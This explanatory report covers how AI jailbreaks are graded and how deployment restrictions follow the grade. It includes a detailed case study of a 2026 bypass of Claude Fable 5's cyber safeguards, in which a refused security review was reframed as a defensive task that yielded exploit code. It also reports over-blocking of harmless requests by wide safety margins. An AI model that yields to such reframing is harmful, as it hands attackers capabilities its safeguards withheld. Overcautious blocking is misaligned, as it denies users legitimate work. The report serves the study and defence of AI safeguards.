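# Grading AI Jailbreaks and Matching Deployment Restrictions to the Grade

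## What a jailbreak is and why severity has to be graded

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to do something its safeguards were meant to prevent. The models concerned are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from enormous collections of text, and some of what they learn is as useful to criminals as to everyone else. For example, knowledge of how pathogens work helps people develop vaccines, but it could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Removing all such material from the training data would severely degrade the models for science, medicine and security work, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an account of practice among the large AI companies. Developers therefore leave much of this knowledge in the models and restrict what users can get from them.

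Jailbreaks defeat those restrictions to very different degrees. Whoever receives a report of a jailbreak has to judge how serious it is and then decide what to do about a model that millions of people may be using.

### The layers of safeguards

Developers use several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems running alongside the model, check requests and outputs and block those they classify as harmful. Access rules determine who can use which capabilities. Monitoring detects patterns of misuse across many conversations, and the developer can suspend or ban the accounts responsible.

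OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses all of these on its GPT-5.6 models. The reason, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), is that severe harm takes several successful steps in a row, so an attacker who gets through one step still faces barriers at the next.

Because of this layering, a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which layers were running. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, refused 59% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. These figures cover only the model's own refusals. In the finished product, a classifier can still catch a prompt that the model fails to refuse, so the share of such attacks that succeed against Sol could be lower than 41%.

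### Safety classifiers and the safety margin

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, builds its classifiers from a written list of harmless content, such as help with college chemistry homework, and harmful content, such as the synthesis of the most tightly controlled chemicals. It calls this list a constitution. Anthropic uses the list to generate many artificial prompts and answers, varies their style and language, and trains the classifiers on the result. It also trains them on a fixed set of harmless queries so that they do not block too much. The first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

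OpenAI screens conversations in two stages. A fast classifier picks out those that touch on biology or cybersecurity, and a slower model trained to reason about safety then decides whether to block the answer. On a deliberately difficult test set, OpenAI found that the combined system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases.

Any classifier makes mistakes in both directions, and its developer chooses which kind to accept more of. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. This band is the safety margin. In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories, and for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, it aims to treat them as follows:

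| Category | Example of a task | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit, meaning code that uses a software flaw to break in | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other available models can already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
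| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow; any block is probably an error |

The safety margin lies mostly in the low-risk category and extends into the benign one. Anthropic made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

That wide margin also makes the model less useful to harmless users. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% with its safeguards on, which moved it from second place to 94th, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai. Science exam questions are hard for a classifier to separate from dangerous science, so the drop is a poor measure of everyday use, but it shows how much legitimate work a wide margin can flag. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber describes a smaller example, in which its writer asked Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks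 and the classifier sent his request to a weaker model.

Better training can ease the trade-off, but someone still has to set the threshold for a better classifier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as safer with harmful requests than its predecessor and less likely to refuse harmless ones. OpenAI still expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work.

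### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

The safety margin also explains why a successful jailbreak can be nearly harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three cases by what the model outputs when the classifier fails to block a request.

A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer only requests within the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones just beyond it. For example, a user might get past the classifier and have the model look for flaws in a piece of code, but gain almost nothing because other available models would have found the same flaws.

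A narrow harmful jailbreak produces a specific behaviour that the safeguards exist to prevent. For example, it might produce a working exploit for one type of software flaw but fail on every other task. Anthropic rates such jailbreaks as typically low to moderate in severity because their narrowness limits what an attacker can do.

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a range of harmful behaviours. For example, the same technique would get a model to produce exploits, ransomware and tools for exfiltrating data. OpenAI uses the term similarly, for jailbreaks that work across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one.

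These cases are a useful first sort, but they mix how harmful the unblocked behaviour is with how much of it there is. A narrow technique can still do great damage if the one thing it produces is bad enough. Under Anthropic's own grading proposal, a single output, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, can justify a higher grade even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The minor category has a different weakness, which is that the developer sets the safety margin that defines it and usually also decides whether a jailbreak stayed inside that margin. Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported up to the end of June 2026 in this category.

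### Why "no jailbreaks" is a doubtful standard

Developers say they do not expect to meet the simplest rule for releasing a model, which is that nobody can jailbreak it. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust, and OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks will likely exist for any model. When a reported bypass led to restrictions on Fable 5, Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry, as quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026).

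Companies that sell models have a commercial interest in this view, but outside testing supports the factual part of it. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks and fixed what it found. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, still found universal jailbreaks in the cybersecurity domain in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the specific techniques, and the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. The institute's testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and they saw the classifiers' verdicts in real time. Real attackers lack these advantages, so the results are good evidence that the gaps exist but weaker evidence of how quickly an outsider would find them.

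Anthropic's classifiers have held up better against universal jailbreaks. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), testers had found none in one version by January 2026, after over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, though they did find jailbreaks that were not universal. On this evidence, the system would have passed a rule against universal jailbreaks but failed a rule against all jailbreaks. A pass would have covered only the attacks tried by then, and in February the UK institute developed a more powerful method.

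### What the impossibility proofs establish

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Apostol Vassilev, 2026) also offers a mathematical argument that the gaps can never all be closed. Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarized the result in NIST's announcement as "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

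The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev models a guardrail as a checker C(T, p), which returns 1 only if the statement T is true and p is a proof of it that the checker can verify. He then takes a prompt x that the policy forbids and considers this statement:

*T: every program that outputs x is longer than n.*

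Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words, so T is true of infinitely many of them. Now suppose the checker could verify T for one of them. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs, stop at the first verified case and print that prompt, x. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so for large n the program is shorter than n. But if T is true of x, no program that short can print it. So for large n the checker can never verify T, although T is often true.

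The theorem does not establish Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The statement the checker cannot verify is about the length of programs, and a guardrail can block x without settling it. For example, a guardrail that blocks every prompt is finite and lets no attack through, though it makes the model useless. The same objection applies to Vassilev's version for prompts of limited length, which is the case for real models.

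An impossibility result about guards is useful only if it takes into account the harmless requests they block. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) does this by examining when a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. If a model can produce any finite string, such a guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether an output violates it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run is not, so any guard that blocks all such programs must also block infinitely many harmless ones. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect guard exists in principle, but no general method can construct it from the length limit.

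Neither proof shows how many resources an attack requires. Vassilev's proof gives no method for finding the prompts, so he advises developers to keep searching for weaknesses, keep updating their guardrails and prepare to recover quickly, until finding a new exploit takes more resources than attackers have. In Amer and colleagues' analysis, a given use of the model comes from an attacker with probability α, the attacker then gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and each such output does damage of at least λ. The expected loss per use is therefore at least α × σ × λ, however rarely the guard errs in ordinary use. The theorems supply none of these numbers, so someone has to measure them. Amer and colleagues therefore advise against rules of the form "never output X" where X depends on meaning or effect. They recommend rules that state a tolerated error rate for a specified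 pattern of use and a specified adversary.

### From a finding to a response

If every model has jailbreaks, we learn little from the news alone that someone has found one. Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek reported that a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and determined that some outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. A universal jailbreak that produced working exploits would have made the same headline, even though it would have been much more severe.

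Software also always contains flaws, so the industry scores them by severity to decide what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need the same treatment. The newsletter relies too heavily on Vassilev's proof, but its argument holds without the proof as long as developers receive more findings than they can treat as emergencies. Anthropic adds that without an agreed measure, governments have no standard for when to act. In mid-2026 it proposed a five-level scale for cybersecurity, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), and by September OpenAI was also working with other companies on a common rating system.

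The possible responses range from the barely noticeable to the drastic:

- **Patching:** the developer changes a classifier or the model so that the reported technique stops working.
- **Gating:** the developer limits the model, or one of its capabilities, to vetted users.
- **Geofencing:** the developer limits access by country or nationality.
- **Withdrawal:** the developer takes the model offline for all users.

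A patch may block a few more harmless requests, while a withdrawal blocks all of them, so it seems reasonable to reserve harsher measures for more severe findings. That has not always happened. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 under US export controls prompted by a bypass that the company classed as minor. There is also a serious argument for acting before the grade is settled, because early grades rest on incomplete tests, often the developer's own, and an attack that succeeds in the meantime cannot be undone. Whether the response should match the grade depends largely on how well anyone can measure severity in the days after a report arrives.

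## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government had roughly a day to agree on how serious the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was. They had no shared severity scale and did not reach an agreement.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells US officials about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
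| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic takes both models offline |
| 26 June | The department lets a group of approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

### How the report reached the government

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic considered the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws too dangerous for general release, so it offered Mythos 5 only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work, and released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. Any jailbreak of Fable 5 raised the question of whether outsiders could now use capabilities meant only for Glasswing members.

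Relations between the company and the government were already bad. In March the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use of its models. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that around the start of June the administration threatened export controls because Anthropic had let a foreign entity that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party use Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without needing a threat. A White House official called the Pentagon dispute completely unrelated to the June order, but this history makes it hard to tell how much the government was reacting to the jailbreak itself.

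The report came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers tested Fable 5 just after the release, found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him, including those of other companies. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

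The two sides describe 12 June differently. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no further details. The Commerce Department's written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

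### What the Amazon researchers found

The fullest public description of the Amazon paper comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws. Anthropic had shared the paper with her and asked for her opinion. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly recorded flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to review the code for security problems but carried out a defensive task on the same code. The researchers then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps.

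After its own review, Anthropic confirmed that the technique had led Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The company's first statement, on 12 June, had mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", so the public account became somewhat more serious over those two weeks.

Anthropic then checked whether other models could find the same vulnerabilities, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all did. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the single exploit demonstration reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability specific to Mythos-class models.

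This replication is the best published evidence on the case, and it supports Anthropic's view of what the researchers had extracted. It is weaker evidence about what they might have extracted with more time. Anthropic did not report how many attempts each model needed, and it had a strong interest in the result. The test also used known and planted flaws, so it cannot show whether the same technique would uncover unknown flaws in important software. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, thought it would not. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel and have it find all the security bugs, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise.

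### The government's reasons

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the official reason in his letter of 12 June, writing that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter gave no evidence of this risk. Bloomberg, in a report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), found that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, and Anthropic made the same complaint.

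David Sacks, a technology investor who advises the White House, gave the more detailed public account a day later. He wrote on X that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused, according to Sacks. Sacks said the government then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) also reports his argument that, because Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, a bypass that let someone operate it could hardly be minor.

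Other officials made similar points anonymously. One told Axios that competing models posed no comparable threat because none had passed the level of ability set by Mythos. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough. We Got This Covered, an entertainment site relaying a Politico story, quoted a White House official as saying that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings. Verification would show that the technique worked, which Anthropic never denied, but not how much it helped an attacker.

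These statements rest on a reasonable argument about uncertainty. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had produced so far, while the government judged it by what the underlying model could do if the safeguards failed completely. A bypass of Fable 5 might be the first step toward unlocking much stronger abilities than a weak model has, and on 12 June nobody outside Anthropic had had time to find out whether it was. The argument justifies a short precautionary pause better than it justifies a suspension lasting until July, because Anthropic and the government could test the technique within days.

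Officials also seem to have disagreed, or changed their minds, about what would satisfy them. Sacks asked for a fix to one jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan, citing press accounts, reported that officials were demanding guardrails for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. No model meets that standard, so insisting on it could have kept Fable 5 offline indefinitely.

### Anthropic's reply and the security experts

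Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the finding as a narrow jailbreak that gave attackers no capability specific to Mythos. The company said that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass, that defenders used this ability every day, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Its strategy had been to make jailbreaks narrow or resource-intensive and to catch the rest through monitoring, for which it had begun keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted this done through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

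A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never declined to fix anything and had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was that the issue was not real and that it would do nothing. Anthropic did not withdraw the model until the written order came. Whether it also refused a fix depends on what was said in private calls, which the participants remember differently.

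Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that the Amazon researchers had bypassed a guardrail. In her view, Fable 5 had found flaws, repaired them and tested the repairs, which is what defenders most need from such a model. She argued that no one could meaningfully fix this behaviour and that any attempt would only make the model less useful for defence. Her reading deserves weight because she had seen the paper and has long experience of vulnerability disclosure, including a seat on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. But a model must find a flaw before it can repair it, so the same output can help an attacker, and a request that is ordinary for defenders can still be one that a safeguard was designed to stop.

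Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. By 14 June more than 80 security executives and experts had signed it, including people from Nvidia and Adobe. They argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They said GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and a Chinese Kimi model could do what had alarmed the White House, and warned that the order took the best tools away from defenders. The signatures show how widely security professionals valued the model but add little evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the Amazon paper, and she wrote that her fellow signatories had not yet read it.

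Stamos told Axios that the worrying ability was writing a "proof of concept", a demonstration that someone can exploit a flaw, and that only Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. If he is right, the technique did not unlock the model's most dangerous abilities.

### Why the order shut the model down for everyone

Lutnick's order required a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, but it did not require Anthropic to shut anything down. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. The order therefore applied to a French engineer in San Francisco as well as one in Paris, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

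The order took effect at once, and breaking it carried criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since foreign nationals inside the country would still have had access. Many users also reached the model indirectly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned affected companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that sending a foreign employee's request to the model through an internal tool or automated agent could also count as a deemed export. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

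The shutdown disrupted work for people who had nothing to do with the jailbreak. Developers found automated work frozen partway through, and companies hurried to substitute rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Several European politicians saw the episode as a reason to reduce their countries' dependence on American AI.

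The letter's legal basis was untested. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two provisions cited in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department tell a single company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. Such a notice is called an "is-informed" letter, and the department can send one without first making a general rule.

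Mayer Brown found some factual basis for the concern about foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported offensive abilities. It had stronger doubts about whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user receives the model's answers but not its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. In three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau had treated remote use of software as outside its rules, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that power. Mayer Brown also knew of no precedent for using rules about military intelligence in specific countries to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing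 in part that it exceeded the department's authority.

In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) on 18 June, four representatives from both parties asked which technical evaluations supported the order, whether other public models had the same capability, and what criteria the department would use to lift the restriction. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, answered some related questions at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. He said assessment was the responsibility of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and that other agencies had not reviewed the order because it did not require such a review.

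### What ended the suspension

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington on the first weekend, and meetings continued almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, returned first because the government could approve its users one by one. On 27 June, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had still not approved Fable 5's return.

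For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier aimed at the behaviour in the Amazon report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic, and in the remaining cases the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure applies to one technique, so it does not measure how often a different jailbreak would succeed. Anthropic also said the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris was therefore wrong that no one could block the behaviour but largely right about the downside, because Anthropic made the model somewhat worse for defenders to remove an ability that attackers could get elsewhere.

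CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change. By Anthropic's account, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the government, because it suggests that its own testing centre thought well of the safeguards that the Commerce Department had treated as inadequate on 12 June. However, only Anthropic has reported the finding, and safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap that needs fixing.

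Anthropic also made four commitments to the US government:

- For models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give government partners earlier access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them test.
- When it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
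- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and other companies toward a voluntary common standard for security and evaluation.

Work on a shared severity scale began at the same time, with Amazon among the partners.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited the export bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. He did not say which change had reduced those risks. Only the classifier acted directly on the jailbreak. The commitments mainly concern future models and findings, so they may have done more to restore trust than to make Fable 5 safer. The government accepted a patch for one technique and let the model return, expecting that people would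 find other jailbreaks.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the argument in June was about who had behaved badly, but several disagreements were about the jailbreak itself, and tests or records could have narrowed them:

- **Whether it was a jailbreak.** Sacks described a breach of the guardrails around a cyberweapon, Anthropic a borderline case within its safety margin, and Moussouris an ordinary defensive request.
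- **How much work it took.** Anthropic's officials called the technique relatively simple, while Moussouris described a manual process of several steps. Neither side published a success rate or a cost per attempt.
- **How many harmful tasks it unblocked.** Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic found one type of behaviour, with a single exploit demonstration.
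- **What kind of flaws it could find.** Mayer Brown, summarising public reports, mentioned previously unknown vulnerabilities and working exploit code. Moussouris's description of the test material includes only recorded and planted flaws.
- **Whether it gave attackers anything new.** Anthropic's replication on weaker models indicates that it did not. The administration maintained that Mythos-class models were in a category of their own, and published no comparison.
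- **Whether anyone hostile already had it.** Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, and Nolan wrote that the suspicion extended to use of the jailbreak itself. No evidence for either became public, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

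## Reproducing the jailbreak: success rate, skill and cost

A developer needs to know a jailbreak's success rate and cost per attempt early on. Both figures were missing from the public record on the Amazon finding. A technique that works once in a hundred tries for a specialist is less urgent than one that works every time for anyone who has the text. To get these figures, the developer has to run the jailbreak repeatedly and record how often it succeeds and what each attempt costs.

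### Repeating the finding

The test should run on the production system with all safeguards on, because testing the model alone measures only the model's own refusals. The tester also has to check which model produced each answer, since Fable 5's classifier passes some requests to a weaker model.

The tester then needs a control, which means sending the same requests without the technique. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. The Amazon researchers had a control because they also asked Fable 5 directly for a security review, which it refused. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) includes this comparison in its benchmark. It subtracts the share of safe answers under attack from the share of safe answers to plain harmful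 requests, so a system that falls from 95% to 70% has a "resilience gap" of 25 points.

Goel and colleagues also list the records an auditor would need: prompts and responses with timestamps, the model version, the attack configuration, the random seeds and the evaluator settings. The records should also include the number of trials, counting failures. The version matters because developers can change a classifier without renaming the model. Fable 5 had a new classifier when it returned on 1 July, so a tester whose attempt at the Amazon technique failed that week would have learned something about the patch but nothing about the original report.

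Other settings can matter as much. In Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026), the success rates of single-message attacks and attacks spread over a conversation differed by as much as 55 percentage points, and neither kind was always more successful. Models also tend to resist attacks better when they reason longer before answering, according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI.

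### Deciding what counts as a success

Human experts are the best judges of whether an answer helps an attacker, but they cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers, so testers rely on automatic judges. *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the predictable mistakes that each type of automatic judge makes. The simplest judges search for phrases such as "Sure, here is" and count a success even if a refusal follows. Toxicity detectors flag offensive text that has nothing to do with the request. Language models make better judges, but they usually rate an answer as a whole, so a tidy list of steps with no usable content can pass for real instructions.

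JADES marks answers more like an examiner with a marking scheme:

1. A language model splits the harmful request into at most five sub-questions and gives each a weight *wᵢ*, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. A second step deletes irrelevant sentences from the answer, and a third matches the remaining sentences to the sub-questions.
3. A judge gives each sub-answer a score *sᵢ* on a five-level scale from 0 to 1.
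4. The overall score is the weighted sum, Σ *wᵢsᵢ*. A score of 0.25 or less is a failure, 0.75 or more is a success, and anything between is a partial success.

Suppose the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the sub-answers score 1, 0.75 and 0.25. The total is 0.2 + 0.225 + 0.125 = 0.55, a partial success. Grading only for a cooperative tone would have recorded a full success.

On 400 answers that people had labelled, JADES matched the human labels 98.5% of the time when partial successes counted as successes, and 86.3% of the time when they were a separate category. Chu and colleagues then used JADES to rescore five known attacks. One attack's success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 93% to 69%, and for every attack at least three quarters of the remaining successes were only partial.

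Those models are old, so the size of the correction may not carry over to current ones. The weighted sum can also overrate an incomplete answer. One that covers four of five equally weighted parts perfectly scores 0.8, which counts as a full success, even if nothing works without the missing part. In cybersecurity, a tester can often check whether an answer works by running the code. Testing a laboratory procedure would be dangerous, so an expert has to read it instead. Chu and colleagues offer an optional fact-checking step for answers that are detailed but wrong. On a separate set of 200 answers, it raised accuracy by more than ten points, to 97%.

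The criteria should also depend on the type of harm. *SceneJailEval*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues, observes that factual accuracy matters when a model helps with a violent crime but is barely relevant to hate speech. It chooses and weights the criteria separately for each of 14 kinds of harm.

The effect of a judge's errors on the measured success rate depends on how common real successes are. Timm and colleagues compared their automatic judge with human labels on 600 answers. The judge marked 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. At those error rates, a technique that works half the time would appear to work 39% of the time. One that works 1% of the time would appear to work 3% of the time, and three quarters of its apparent successes would be false. A high measured rate is therefore more likely to be an underestimate, and a tester who measures a very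 low rate should have a person read every flagged answer.

The human labels contained mistakes too. Reviewers rechecked the 84 answers on which the judge and the first labeller disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the judge on 18.

### What the count shows

Suppose the technique works in 6 of 40 trials, a rate of 15%. With so few trials, the true rate could be quite different. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval:

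(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate (0.15), n is the number of trials (40), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 7% to 29%.

An attacker who can retry cares mostly about succeeding at least once. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The table compares an attacker who gets 20 attempts with one whose account the developer bans after three.

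| Attempts | If the true rate is 7% | If it is 15% | If it is 29% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 77% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 3, then a ban | 20% | 39% | 64% |

At the measured success rate of 15%, banning an attacker after three attempts does more good than a partial patch. If a patch halved the rate to 7.5%, an attacker who made 20 attempts would still have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once.

A developer who cannot reproduce a finding should also be careful about dismissing the report. A technique with a true success rate of 15% will fail ten times in a row about 20% of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence against it. After n failures and no successes, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 7.5% for 40 failures.

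These calculations assume that the trials are independent, but often they aren't. The technique might work every time on 15% of requests and never on the others, in which case sending the same request 20 times is no better than sending it once. Testers can check for this by repeating each request several times.

Attackers also learn from refusals, so their tenth attempt may have a better chance than their first. A ban ends the attempts only if the attacker cannot open another account. With seven accounts and three attempts on each, the attacker is back to 21 attempts and a 97% chance of succeeding.

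### Expert time

A success rate measures how reliably a jailbreak works once someone has it. The UK AI Security Institute also measures how hard a jailbreak is to find, by recording how long its experts take to develop a universal one. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, using jailbreaks meant to elicit help with biological misuse. The first system took 10 minutes to jailbreak and the second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

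The expert testing the first system had only to find and apply a publicly known weakness, whereas the expert testing the second had to invent a technique. The second system therefore resisted the attacks its tester tried that exploit known weaknesses, which is valuable because most would-be attackers are not experts. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack.

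The progress was uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, one of the institute's researchers, said a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's classifiers, were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into their defences.

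The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so the hours it reports measure how long the safeguards delay an expert. Those hours also depend on what the expert can see. Testers had inside access in the institute's GPT-5.6 tests, so their times are not comparable with an outsider's.

### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

A jailbreak's cost in dollars is easier to compare than the hours one team spent on it, if every model faces the same attacks. In July 2026 FAR.AI published a leaderboard based on this principle. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 candidate techniques. They generated 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500.

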